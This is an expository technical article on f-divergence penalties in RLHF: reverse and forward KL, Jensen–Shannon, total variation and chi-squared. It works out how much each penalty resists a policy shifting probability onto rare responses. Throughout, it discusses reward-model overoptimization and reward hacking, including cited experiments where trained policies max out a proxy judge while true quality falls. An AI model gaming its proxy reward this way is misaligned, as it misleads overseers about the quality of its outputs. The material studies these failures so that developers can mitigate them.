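# Bounded and unbounded divergence penalties and the cost of low-probability responses

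## What does it mean to keep a language model close to a reference model?

A divergence penalty is a quantity that developers subtract from the reward while training a language model, so that the reward falls as the probabilities of the model's responses shift away from those of an earlier version, the reference model. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting a language model to human preferences once it has learned to predict text. There are many ways to measure the shift as a single number. Some of these measures have a maximum, and others grow without limit. The difference matters most for responses that the reference model would almost never have produced.

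### The training objective

A prompt is the text a user submits, and a response is the text the model returns. The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole response y given the prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of these token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and in RLHF the policy is the language model. From here on, we hold the prompt fixed and write π(y) instead of π(y | x).

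*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers fine-tune the model on example responses. They then sample pairs of responses from the SFT model and ask people which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives each response y a single score, r(y). The training assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, under which a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If y₁ scores one point higher than y₂, a person has a 73 percent chance of preferring it, and if it scores three points higher, the chance is 95 percent. Because the probability depends only on the difference, a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

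That score is the proxy reward. The quality it is meant to measure is the true reward, which nobody observes directly. The gap between the two can vary across responses because the training pairs came from the SFT model. Suppose a developer collects 90,000 pairs, or 180,000 responses. A kind of response that the SFT model produces once in a million tries will most likely not appear among them, so the reward model's score for it is an extrapolation.

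In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to earn a high proxy reward while a penalty holds it near a fixed reference policy, π_ref. The reference is typically the model as it stood after SFT, as Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*. Training maximises

(average proxy reward under π) − β × D(π, π_ref)

where D is a divergence, a number that is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β is an exchange rate between reward and divergence. With β at zero nothing in the objective restrains the policy, and with a very large β the policy hardly moves.

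Lambert reports in *Regularization*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that most implementations as of 2026 use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for D. Estimating it takes little computation. The training program samples a response y from the current policy, adds up the log probabilities that the policy and the reference each give to its tokens, and subtracts the reference's total from the policy's to get log π(y) − log π_ref(y). The average of this difference over many samples estimates the KL divergence. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Reverse KL* that the penalised objective then amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on an altered reward, the proxy score minus β times this difference.

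### Overoptimization

Developers keep the policy close to the reference mainly because of overoptimization, in which true reward falls past some point in training while proxy reward keeps rising. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A prompt has three possible responses, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 under the reference and true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes acceptability with a spurious feature that the third response has, so it scores that response highest. It still ranks the two common responses correctly, so anyone who checked it on samples from the reference would find it informative. A policy that fully optimizes the proxy always gives the third response, and average acceptability drops from about 0.74 under the reference to 0.4.

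The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which they held back a tenth for validation, and on the rest they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which one draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score first rose and later declined. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the gain in gold score as

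best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

with constants a and b that depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which puts the peak farther out. The best-of-n formula also passed a fair test: they chose it on data up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

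"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used no KL penalty in most of its reinforcement learning runs. Adding one made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given KL distance the policy was no better than without it, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The paper notes that this result might be sensitive to training settings. It also cautions against treating KL as a universal measure of optimization, since reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n did for a comparable effect, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while barely increasing KL.

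These were GPT-3-era models, but later work found the same pattern. Ono and colleagues repeated the gold-model design in 2026 with policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy and β = 0.01, ordinary penalised training reached its best gold reward at a KL of around 100. After that, the gold reward collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising, and the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell toward 50 percent, which is chance level. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, the same training lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's win rate against human-generated responses from the SFT model's 37.8 percent to 26.9 percent. The training did not always do harm, since it raised a 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate on summarization from 35.6 to 89.9 percent.

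*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in somewhat larger models. Policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters were trained against judges of up to 14 billion that gave a score from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. Most of the policies eventually earned a 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from a much larger gold judge fell. A bigger training judge delayed the fall, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent it. In all of these experiments a model stands in for the human, so they measure how far a proxy departs from a better model, not that model's own errors about people.

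### Density ratios and five divergences

A KL penalty that fails to stop overoptimization is one reason researchers have tried other divergences. Wang and colleagues had a different one, namely that RLHF with a KL penalty tends to narrow the range of what a model writes. Nearly all of the candidates are functions of a single quantity, the density ratio

t(y) = π(y) / π_ref(y)

which is how many times likelier the trained policy makes a response than the reference does. A ratio of 1 means no change, 100 means a hundredfold rise, and 0 means that the policy has dropped the response altogether. Averaged under the reference, t always equals 1, since the policy's probabilities must sum to one.

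An f-divergence is the average under π_ref of f(t), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Convexity makes it a sensible penalty. By Jensen's inequality, the average of f(t) is at least f of the average ratio, which is f(1) = 0, so the divergence is never negative. The choice of f determines how steeply the penalty rises as t moves away from 1 in either direction.

| Divergence | f(t) | The same thing written out |
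|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ ∣t − 1∣ | half the sum of ∣π(y) − π_ref(y)∣ |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ [t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2)] | ½ KL(π‖m) + ½ KL(π_ref‖m), with m = ½(π + π_ref) |
| Reverse KL | t log t | KL(π‖π_ref), the average of log t under π |
| Forward KL | −log t | KL(π_ref‖π), the average of −log t under π_ref |
| Chi-squared | ½ (t − 1)² | half the average of (t − 1)² under π_ref |

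Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one set of responses. Reverse KL averages over responses from the trained policy and, as Lambert explains, becomes large when that policy puts substantial probability where the reference puts little. Forward KL averages over responses from the reference, so it becomes large when the trained policy gives little probability to responses that the reference produces often. Here, as in most of the RLHF literature, "KL" alone means reverse KL. Jensen–Shannon compares each policy with the midpoint between them. It never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, because neither policy can give a response more than twice the probability that the midpoint gives it.

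Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both omit the factors of ½ from Jensen–Shannon and chi-squared, which doubles the divergence and raises the Jensen–Shannon maximum to 2 log 2. A β of 0.1 in their convention is therefore a β of 0.2 in the table's. Papers can also write f differently without changing the divergence, because adding a multiple of (t − 1) to f adds a term that averages to zero under the reference. For example, reverse KL appears in some papers as t log t and in others as t log t − t + 1.

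All five divergences compare distributions over whole responses. A developer can compute the two KL divergences token by token and get the same result, because the log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. The other three can't be broken into a sum over tokens this way. Summing a Jensen–Shannon term over every token gives a different penalty from the whole-response divergence, and its maximum grows with the length of the response.

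### Penalty or budget

A penalty subtracts β times the divergence from the reward without limiting how far the policy can move, whereas a budget caps the divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a budget, maximising the average proxy reward among all policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most K.

For a fixed reward function, a penalty and a budget are closely related. Because the average reward is linear in the policy and the divergence is convex, for every positive budget there is some β at which the budget's best policy also maximises the penalised objective. They behave differently when the reward changes. If a new reward model spreads its scores twice as widely, keeping the old β makes the penalty half as strong relative to the reward, whereas a budget still sets the same limit on the divergence. If the divergence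 has a maximum, a budget at or above that maximum allows every policy.

Best-of-n sampling sets a KL budget implicitly through the choice of n, since Gao and colleagues compute its KL as log n − (n − 1)/n. The appropriate budget depends on the data used to train the proxy. Aouad and colleagues treat true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s and prove that a KL budget of K allows an average gain of at most s√(2K). They also prove an upper bound on this gain that depends only on the preference data, and conclude that the budget should grow like the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a given prompt. Even if all 300,000 comparisons in their largest run were relevant, that logarithm would be only 12.6. Ono and colleagues observed a peak at a much larger KL, near 100, which fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning uses KL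 inefficiently.

### Why "rare" has to describe a class of responses

The reference model almost never gives any particular long response. If each of 200 tokens had probability one half, the complete text would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, however ordinary it was. Rarity is therefore informative only for a set of responses that share a property, such as answers in the wrong language or answers that cite an invented source. Call such a set A, and let p be the total probability that the reference gives it and q the total that the trained policy gives it. A is a rare response class when p is small.

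With this grouping, a distribution over an astronomical number of texts shrinks to two outcomes, inside A and outside it. The simplification is safe in one direction, because grouping responses can only lower an f-divergence:

D(π, π_ref) ≥ p·f(q/p) + (1 − p)·f((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The proof applies Jensen's inequality again, once inside A and once outside. Within A, the mean density ratio under the reference is q/p, so the mean of f(t) there is at least f(q/p). The same step outside A gives the second term. Aouad and colleagues use the KL case in one of their proofs, where they discard the record of which random subset a selection rule drew from. Discarding that record cannot raise the divergence.

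Grouping responses into two classes can understate the KL divergence, as the three-response example shows. Suppose the third response is the rare class, with p = 0.02, and training raises its probability to q = 0.5. The two-outcome formula gives a KL divergence of 1.27. If the policy splits the remaining half evenly between the two common responses, as the reference did, the full KL is also 1.27. If it puts that half entirely on the first response, the full KL is 1.62. The extra 0.35 comes from the change among the common responses, which the two-outcome formula ignores.

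The bound is exact when the policy multiplies the reference probability of every response in A by one factor and that of every response outside A by another. The two-outcome value is enough to show that moving probability onto A incurs a large penalty, since no redistribution within A or outside it can bring the penalty below that value. To show that the penalty can be small, one needs a policy that attains the bound, and the policy with those two constant factors does. A policy that concentrates on a single unusual response in A may incur a much larger penalty.

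The argument extends from one prompt to many because an f-divergence is jointly convex in its two distributions. Computing the bound from p and q averaged over prompts therefore gives a value no higher than the average of the per-prompt bounds. A class that is rare on average may still be common for a few prompts, and shifting probability onto it for those prompts incurs a much smaller penalty.

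## Which divergences are bounded, and what does a move onto a rare response cost?

An f-divergence is bounded if and only if two numbers are finite. The first is f(0), the value of f at a density ratio of zero, which sets the penalty for dropping responses that the reference gives. The second is the tail slope, the limit of f(t)/t as the density ratio t grows, which sets the penalty for adding responses that the reference almost never gives. Only the tail slope determines whether the penalty for favouring a class keeps rising as the class gets rarer. So if f(0) is infinite and the tail slope is finite, the divergence is unbounded, but the penalty for favouring a class levels off as the class gets rarer.

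### The range result

Every f-divergence has a tail slope, finite or infinite. Draw a straight line from the point (1, 0) on the graph of f to the point (t, f(t)). Because f is convex, the line never gets flatter as t grows, so its slope either approaches a finite limit or increases forever. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017), which uses the name "maximal slope" for this limit, notes that the line could start at any other point on the graph and the limit would be the same. Write L for it. The largest value that the divergence can take, over all pairs of distributions, is

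f(0) + L

*A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2018) calls this Vajda's "range of values theorem", and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) gives a short proof. Because f is convex, it never rises above the line that starts at f(0) and has slope L, so f(t) ≤ f(0) + L·t for every t. Averaging both sides under the reference gives the divergence on the left and f(0) + L on the right, because t averages to 1.

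Two distributions that have no responses in common reach this maximum. *Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* (2026) proves that no other pair does when the maximum is finite and positive. Language models normally give every token nonzero probability, so a trained policy can come close to the maximum but can't reach it.

Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, split any f-divergence into three parts, and the split shows what each number contributes:

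D(π, π_ref) = f(0) × (reference's total probability on responses the policy never gives)
+ L × (policy's total probability on responses the reference never gives)
+ (sum of π_ref(y)·f(t(y)) over the responses that both give)

Suppose the policy drops a class that made up a tenth of the reference's responses, moves that tenth to a class the reference never produced, and leaves everything else unchanged. The unchanged responses have a density ratio of 1 and contribute nothing, so the divergence is one tenth of f(0) + L. According to *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities*, no other pair of distributions at the same total variation distance has a larger divergence. Moving a tenth of the probability therefore gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at most 0.069, wherever the probability goes.

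### The two numbers for six divergences

The sum f(0) + L doesn't depend on how f is written, but the individual values do. Adding c(t − 1) to f leaves the divergence unchanged, but lowers f(0) by c and raises L by c. For example, the squared Hellinger distance, half the sum of (√π(y) − √π_ref(y))², can be written with f(t) = 1 − √t, which gives f(0) = 1 and L = 0, or with f(t) = ½(√t − 1)², which gives f(0) = L = ½.

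Comparing penalties requires a common convention, and the useful one is to make f flat at t = 1, so that f is never negative and a slight change in a response's probability adds almost no penalty. Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, a paper on optimization under uncertainty, make the same adjustment by adding −f′(1)·(t − 1) to f.

In this convention, the tail slope of a smooth f equals the total rise in its derivative from t = 1 to infinity, so it is easy to find from any paper's version of f. Wu and colleagues list the derivative for forward KL as −1/t, which rises from −1 to 0, so the tail slope is 1. For reverse KL they list log t + 1, which grows without bound, so the tail slope is infinite. Their derivative for Jensen–Shannon, log(2t/(1 + t)), rises from 0 to log 2, and the factor of ½ used here makes the tail slope ½ log 2. Total variation,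 in the form ½ ∣t − 1∣, has its minimum at a corner at t = 1 instead of a flat point.

| Divergence | f(0) | Tail slope | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35 | ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Squared Hellinger | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| Forward KL | infinite | 1 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | ½ | infinite | infinite |

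Symmetry explains some of the pattern. Sason and Verdú show that exchanging the two distributions replaces f(t) with t·f(1/t), which swaps f(0) and L. Total variation, Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger give the same value in either order, so f(0) and L must be equal for each of them. Exchanging the distributions turns one KL divergence into the other, so their rows have the same two values in swapped order.

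Swapping the reference and the policy also changes chi-squared, giving it an infinite f(0) and a tail slope of only ½. Authors use the name for both orders, so a claim that "chi-squared" strongly penalizes rare responses holds only if the squared difference is divided by the reference's probability.

### Raising a rare class to one half

Suppose training raises a rare response class from p to q = ½ and keeps the relative probabilities inside the class, and outside it, as they were. The two-outcome formula is then exact and gives these costs:

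| Divergence | p = 10⁻³ | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.212 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.271 | 0.292 | 0.293 |
| Forward KL | 0.685 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Reverse KL | 2.76 | 6.21 | 13.12 |
| Chi-squared | 125 | 125,000 | 1.25 × 10¹¹ |

In the first four rows the cost barely changes as the class goes from one response in a thousand to one in a trillion. The tail slope explains why. For any q, the class's own share of the divergence is p·f(q/p), which equals q times f(t)/t at the ratio t = q/p. With a finite tail slope, f(t)/t soon stops growing. For Jensen–Shannon it has reached 62 percent of its limit when the policy makes a response ten times likelier, and 99 percent at a thousand times. As p goes to zero, the total cost settles at

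q·L + f(1 − q)

where the second term is the cost of making the ordinary responses less likely. For smooth penalties and small q that term is negligible, so L is close to the full price per unit of probability moved. Total variation is an exception because of its corner. Taking probability away from ordinary responses costs as much as adding it to the rare class, and the full price is 1 per unit, twice the tail slope.

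The rows can be compared by the proportional change along each one, which β does not affect, but not by their levels, since a developer can multiply each penalty by a different β. If a developer scales up the Jensen–Shannon penalty thirteenfold to match reverse KL for the one-in-a-thousand class, the scaled penalty is still only 2.8 at one in a trillion, compared with 13.1 for reverse KL.

Reverse KL and chi-squared both have an infinite tail slope, but their costs grow at very different rates. For small p the reverse KL cost is close to

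q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log(1 − q)

so each thousandfold fall in p adds the same amount, 3.45 when q is one half. The chi-squared cost is close to q²/(2p), so each thousandfold fall in p multiplies it by a thousand.

Reverse KL depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it stays fairly small when the policy moves only a little probability. Raising a class from one in a million to one in a hundred makes it ten thousand times more common but gives a reverse KL of only 0.08. Starting from one in a trillion, the reverse KL is 0.22. Forward KL and total variation are about 0.01 in both cases, and Jensen–Shannon is about 0.003. Chi-squared is 50 from one in a million and 50 million from one in a trillion. If a class contains responses that would be harmful even at one in a hundred, an infinite tail slope alone is weak evidence that a penalty guards against them well.

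Inequalities that Sason and Verdú collect show that this ordering holds for all distributions, not only in the two-outcome example. In the units used here, one of them reads

chi-squared ≥ ½(e^KL − 1)

so a policy at a reverse KL of 10 has a chi-squared divergence of at least 11,000. Pinsker's inequality relates reverse KL to total variation, which can be no larger than √(KL/2). Since a bounded divergence never exceeds its maximum times the total variation, a small reverse KL forces every bounded divergence to be small as well. The converse fails. Sason and Verdú point out that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while their KL divergence is arbitrarily large. A policy that gives one response in a hundred from a class the reference practically never produces is an example.

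An unbounded divergence has no upper limit across all possible pairs of distributions. If the reference is fixed and gives positive probability to each of a finite number of responses, reverse KL and chi-squared do have a maximum, which a policy reaches by always giving the response with the lowest probability under the reference. If that response is as unlikely as the 200-token text in the earlier example, the maximum is 139 for reverse KL and about 8 × 10⁵⁹ for chi-squared. These maximums depend on the reference and are far too high to matter when comparing bounded and unbounded divergences. Forward KL has no maximum even with such a reference, because the policy can bring the probability of an ordinary response arbitrarily close to zero.

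### Forward KL

An unbounded penalty does not necessarily resist moves onto rare responses. Forward KL has no maximum, but its row in the cost table is as flat as those of the bounded penalties.

The reason is that forward KL averages −log t over responses drawn from the reference. A class that the reference produces once in a million tries has a weight of one in a million in that average, however common the policy makes it. Almost the entire cost comes from the ordinary responses, which have lost probability to the class. As p goes to zero the cost approaches

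−log(1 − q)

and p no longer appears. The cost is 0.69 when the policy gives half its responses from the class, 2.3 at nine tenths and 4.6 at 99 percent. It does increase without limit as q approaches 1, which the bounded penalties can't match: at 99 percent, total variation is 0.99 and Jensen–Shannon 0.67. Forward KL therefore makes it expensive to abandon ordinary responses altogether. It does nothing to make a one-in-a-trillion class costlier than a one-in-a-thousand class.

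Dropping a common class gives the opposite result. Suppose the reference gives a class 10 percent of the time, training lowers this to one in a million, and the other responses keep their relative probabilities. Forward KL is then 1.06, and it rises to 2.44 if the class falls to one in a trillion. Reverse KL stays near 0.105 even if the policy never gives the class. A developer worried about lost variety would therefore want forward KL, while one worried about strange new responses would want reverse KL, although both are unbounded.

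*On Pairs of f-divergences and their Joint Range* (2010) proves that no constant multiple of forward KL bounds reverse KL, or vice versa. Every pair of positive values is possible, so two distributions can have a forward KL of 0.01 and a reverse KL of 1,000. The forward KL between a trained model and its reference can be low even if the model has learned to give responses that the reference would never give.

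The J-divergence, or Jeffreys divergence, is the sum of forward and reverse KL. Its f(0) and tail slope are both infinite. In the example with p = 10⁻⁶ and q = ½, it equals 6.9, of which 6.2 comes from reverse KL.

### Suppressing and popping

Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of planning decisions, reached the same distinction while working on a different problem. In distributionally robust optimization, a planner must choose an action without knowing the exact probabilities of the events that determine its loss. The planner defines an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions that might be the true one, and picks the action whose average loss is lowest under the worst distribution in the set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who asked how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the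 mean and variance of demand are known.

One common ambiguity set contains every distribution within a fixed divergence of a nominal distribution, such as the observed frequencies of past events. Finding the worst case means maximising average cost over that set, which is the same mathematical problem as maximising average reward under a divergence budget. The nominal distribution corresponds to the reference policy, the cost to the proxy reward, and the worst-case distribution to the trained policy.

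To help planners choose among divergences, Love and Bayraksan classified them by how the worst case can treat individual events, which they call scenarios. A divergence can "suppress" a scenario if the ambiguity set may include a distribution that gives it zero probability although its nominal probability is positive, which requires a finite f(0). A divergence can "pop" a scenario if the set may include a distribution that gives it positive probability although its nominal probability is zero, which requires a finite tail slope. Their classification follows, in the names used here.

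| | Can suppress: f(0) finite | Cannot suppress: f(0) infinite |
|---|---|---|
| **Can pop: tail slope finite** | Total variation, squared Hellinger | Forward KL, chi-squared with its arguments exchanged |
| **Cannot pop: tail slope infinite** | Reverse KL, chi-squared | J-divergence |

Jensen–Shannon is not on their list, but both its numbers are finite, so it belongs in the same cell as total variation and squared Hellinger. Of the four cells, only that one holds bounded divergences. The test for popping divides the divergences differently, since forward KL falls in the same row as the bounded penalties.

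Love and Bayraksan suggest that a planner may wish to avoid divergences that can suppress scenarios when those scenarios come from high-quality observations. They expect that the ability to suppress scenarios may make the solution more robust when the data are poorly sampled or come from opinion.

Kuhn and colleagues work out what happens when a divergence with a finite tail slope pops an outcome. They mix the nominal distribution with a single outcome z₀ that has zero nominal probability, giving weight 1 − θ to the former and θ to the latter. The divergence from the nominal distribution is

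θ·L + f(1 − θ)

which is the limiting cost from the previous example with θ in place of q. The outcome z₀ doesn't appear in it. The divergence registers how much probability has left the nominal distribution's support (the outcomes to which it gives positive probability) but not where that probability went. If a shop's sales records never show demand above 500 units, a demand of 600 and a demand of 60,000 are equally cheap to add. With a forward KL limit of 0.1, the worst case can put 9.5 percent of the probability on either one.

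An infinite tail slope rules this out. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, in this case, the highest probability any distribution in the set can give to an event depends only on the event's nominal probability and the size of the set, and that it falls to zero as the nominal probability does. With a finite tail slope, the highest probability stays above a fixed positive level however small the nominal probability is.

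Some work on distributionally robust optimization avoids popping by a separate rule. Kuhn and colleagues report that researchers often restrict the ambiguity set to distributions that give zero probability wherever the nominal distribution does. The rule works for sales records, where many outcomes have a nominal probability of exactly zero. It has no effect on a language model that gives every response some positive probability, as Wu and colleagues assume. A response class with probability 10⁻¹² satisfies the rule, but penalties with a finite tail slope are almost exactly what they would be if its probability were zero.

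For reverse KL, "cannot pop" is strictly true only of responses the reference can never give, because the penalty for those is infinite. If the reference gives a class of responses one time in a million, making that class account for half of all responses adds a penalty of only 6.2. Whether that prevents the move depends on β and on how much extra reward the class earns.

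## How much extra reward makes the policy abandon the reference for a rare response?

Under total variation, Jensen–Shannon or forward KL, a reward advantage of at most about 2β is enough to move half of the policy's responses onto a class, however small the class's probability p under the reference. Under reverse KL, the advantage needed grows with log(1/p), and under chi-squared it grows in proportion to 1/p. These results come from solving the penalised problem for a simplified reward that takes only two values.

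### The two-class problem

Suppose the proxy gives every response in a rare class A the same score, and that this score is Δ higher than the score of every other response. As before, p and q are the probabilities of A under the reference and the trained policy. Shifting probability within A, or within the remaining responses, earns no reward and can only raise the penalty, so the two-outcome formula is exact for the best policy. Counting scores from that of the ordinary responses, training maximises

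q·Δ − β·[p·f(t) + (1 − p)·f(s)]

where t = q/p is the density ratio inside A and s = (1 − q)/(1 − p) is the density ratio outside it.

Now raise q by a small amount ε. The reward rises by ε·Δ. Inside A the ratio t rises by ε/p, so the first penalty term rises by p·f′(t)·ε/p, which is ε·f′(t). By the same reasoning, the second term changes by −ε·f′(s). At the best q, unless it is 0 or 1, the gain and the cost are equal:

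Δ = β·[f′(t) − f′(s)]

When the proxy gives many different scores, the best policy has a similar form. Wu and colleagues write it as

π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β)

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse function of f′ and λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula requires some conditions on f, which the end of this section explains. Wang and colleagues also print a version that uses r(y)/β alone and divides the result by a constant, but that version is correct only for reverse KL.

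### Solutions for five divergences

For total variation, the penalty is β(q − p) whenever q is above p, so the objective is linear in q with slope Δ − β. Whatever the value of p, the best policy is the reference itself if Δ is below β, and it gives only responses from A if Δ is above β.

For reverse KL, f′(t) = log t + 1, so Δ/β = log(t/s). Substituting for t and s gives

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)]·exp(Δ/β)

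Each extra β of reward multiplies the odds of A by e, about 2.7. The policy produces A half the time when the extra reward Δ equals β log((1 − p)/p).

For chi-squared, f′(t) = t − 1, so Δ/β = t − s. This simplifies to

q = p + p(1 − p)Δ/β

The probability of A rises linearly with Δ, with a slope proportional to p when p is small. It reaches 1 at Δ = β/p.

For forward KL, f′(t) = −1/t, so

Δ/β = (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q

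If p is tiny and q is not, the last term is negligible and q is close to 1 − β/Δ, which holds when Δ is above β. If Δ is below β, q shrinks to zero along with p.

For Jensen–Shannon, f′(t) = ½ log(2t/(1 + t)). Writing E = exp(2Δ/β), the balance condition becomes

t/(1 + t) = E·s/(1 + s)

The left side can never reach 1. It follows that s is below 1/(E − 1), and so the probability left for all the ordinary responses is also below 1/(E − 1). This bound holds for every p. As p goes to zero, t/(1 + t) approaches 1 whenever q stays positive, and the solution approaches

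q = (E − 2)/(E − 1)

which is positive only if E exceeds 2, or Δ exceeds ½β log 2 ≈ 0.347β. Below that threshold almost no probability moves. At E = 3, half of it has moved.

| Divergence | Share of responses from the rare class | Δ that moves half the responses, p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | none below Δ = β, all above it | β |
| Jensen–Shannon | about (E − 2)/(E − 1) once Δ > 0.347β | 0.55β |
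| Forward KL | about 1 − β/Δ once Δ > β | 2β |
| Reverse KL | reference odds × exp(Δ/β) | 13.8β |
| Chi-squared | p + p(1 − p)Δ/β | about 500,000β |

Shifting probability to a very rare class starts to improve the objective once Δ exceeds the penalty added per unit of probability moved. For Jensen–Shannon and forward KL, that penalty is β times the tail slope. For total variation, the corner at t = 1 doubles it from β/2 to β.

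Suppose β = 0.1 and one class of responses scores one point above all others, which corresponds to a 73 percent preference under the Bradley–Terry model. If the reference produces this class once in a million responses, the best policy under total variation always produces it. The class accounts for all but about two in a billion responses under Jensen–Shannon, 90 percent under forward KL, 2.2 percent under reverse KL, and 11 in a million under chi-squared.

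Reverse KL looks much weaker at a lower β, such as the 0.01 that Ono and colleagues used in the summarization run that overoptimized. There, an advantage of 0.14 points is enough to bring a one-in-a-million class to half of all responses, and 0.28 points is enough for a one-in-a-trillion class. If the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, 0.14 points corresponds to a preference of only 53 to 47. Under chi-squared with the same β, a full point would raise the one-in-a-million class to about one response in ten thousand.

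These are the best policies for each objective, but training may not find them. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the current policy, so early on it will almost never sample a one-in-a-trillion class and has no direct signal to raise that class's probability. The class can still become more likely if it shares features with responses that training rewards.

### Comparing penalties with different values of β

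The table does not show that Jensen–Shannon is generally weaker than forward KL, because a developer can choose a different β for each divergence. With Wang and colleagues' doubled form of Jensen–Shannon, for example, half the responses move at an extra reward of 1.1β instead of 0.55β.

One way to put the penalties on the same footing is to make them equal for small changes. When every density ratio is near 1, a smooth f-divergence is close to ½f″(1) times the average of (t − 1)² under the reference. The second derivative f″(1), the curvature, is 1 for both KL divergences and for chi-squared, and ¼ for Jensen–Shannon. It also sets how the policy responds to a small reward difference:

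q ≈ p + p(1 − p)Δ/(β·f″(1))

At the same β, a Jensen–Shannon policy therefore reacts four times as strongly as a reverse KL policy to small reward differences between common responses. Multiplying the Jensen–Shannon penalty by 4 removes this discrepancy.

The next table compares the penalties after this correction and adds two members of the α-divergence family. In Wang and colleagues' notation, α = 0 is reverse KL and α = 1 is forward KL. Every member has a curvature of 1, and for α between 0 and 1 the tail slope is 1/α. Each entry is the reward advantage, in units of β, needed to move half the responses into the rare class.

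| Divergence | p = 10⁻³ | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon × 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Reverse KL | 6.9 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| Chi-squared | 500 | 500,000 | 5 × 10¹¹ |

Matching the curvature moves Jensen–Shannon slightly above forward KL, but its row stays flat. The α = 0.1 divergence is also bounded, since its f(0) and tail slope are both finite, yet its threshold for a one-in-a-thousand class is almost as high as reverse KL's. That threshold rises only to 10β for a one-in-a-trillion class and can never exceed 10.7β. Whether a finite tail slope matters in practice therefore depends on how large the slope is and how rare the worrying responses are.

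A developer could instead multiply the Jensen–Shannon coefficient by about 25, which would make the penalty as strong as reverse KL against a shift to a one-in-a-million class of responses. The penalty on small changes among ordinary responses would then be 6.3 times as steep as under reverse KL, so the policy would learn correspondingly less from small reward differences that may be sound.

Total variation has no curvature to match, because of its corner, and no multiple of it reproduces the gradual response of a smooth penalty.

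### Rewards with more than two values

Real proxies give a range of scores, and the general formula shows how the highest score affects the probabilities of all the other responses. When f is flat at t = 1, f′ can never exceed the tail slope L. If L is finite, (r(y) − λ)/β must therefore stay below L for every response, so λ must be above r_max − βL, where r_max is the highest score. A higher λ lowers the probability of every response, so r_max limits how probable the ordinary responses can be, even if the reference almost never gives the response with that score.

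For Jensen–Shannon, a response that scores g below the maximum satisfies

π(y) < π_ref(y) / (exp(2g/β) − 1)

With a Jensen-Shannon penalty and β = 0.1, a common response that scores half a point below the maximum keeps less than 1/22,000 of its reference probability. Forward KL gives a looser limit, π(y) < π_ref(y)·β/g, where g is how far the response scores below the maximum, so the same response keeps less than a fifth of its reference probability. Neither limit depends on how rare the top-scoring response is.

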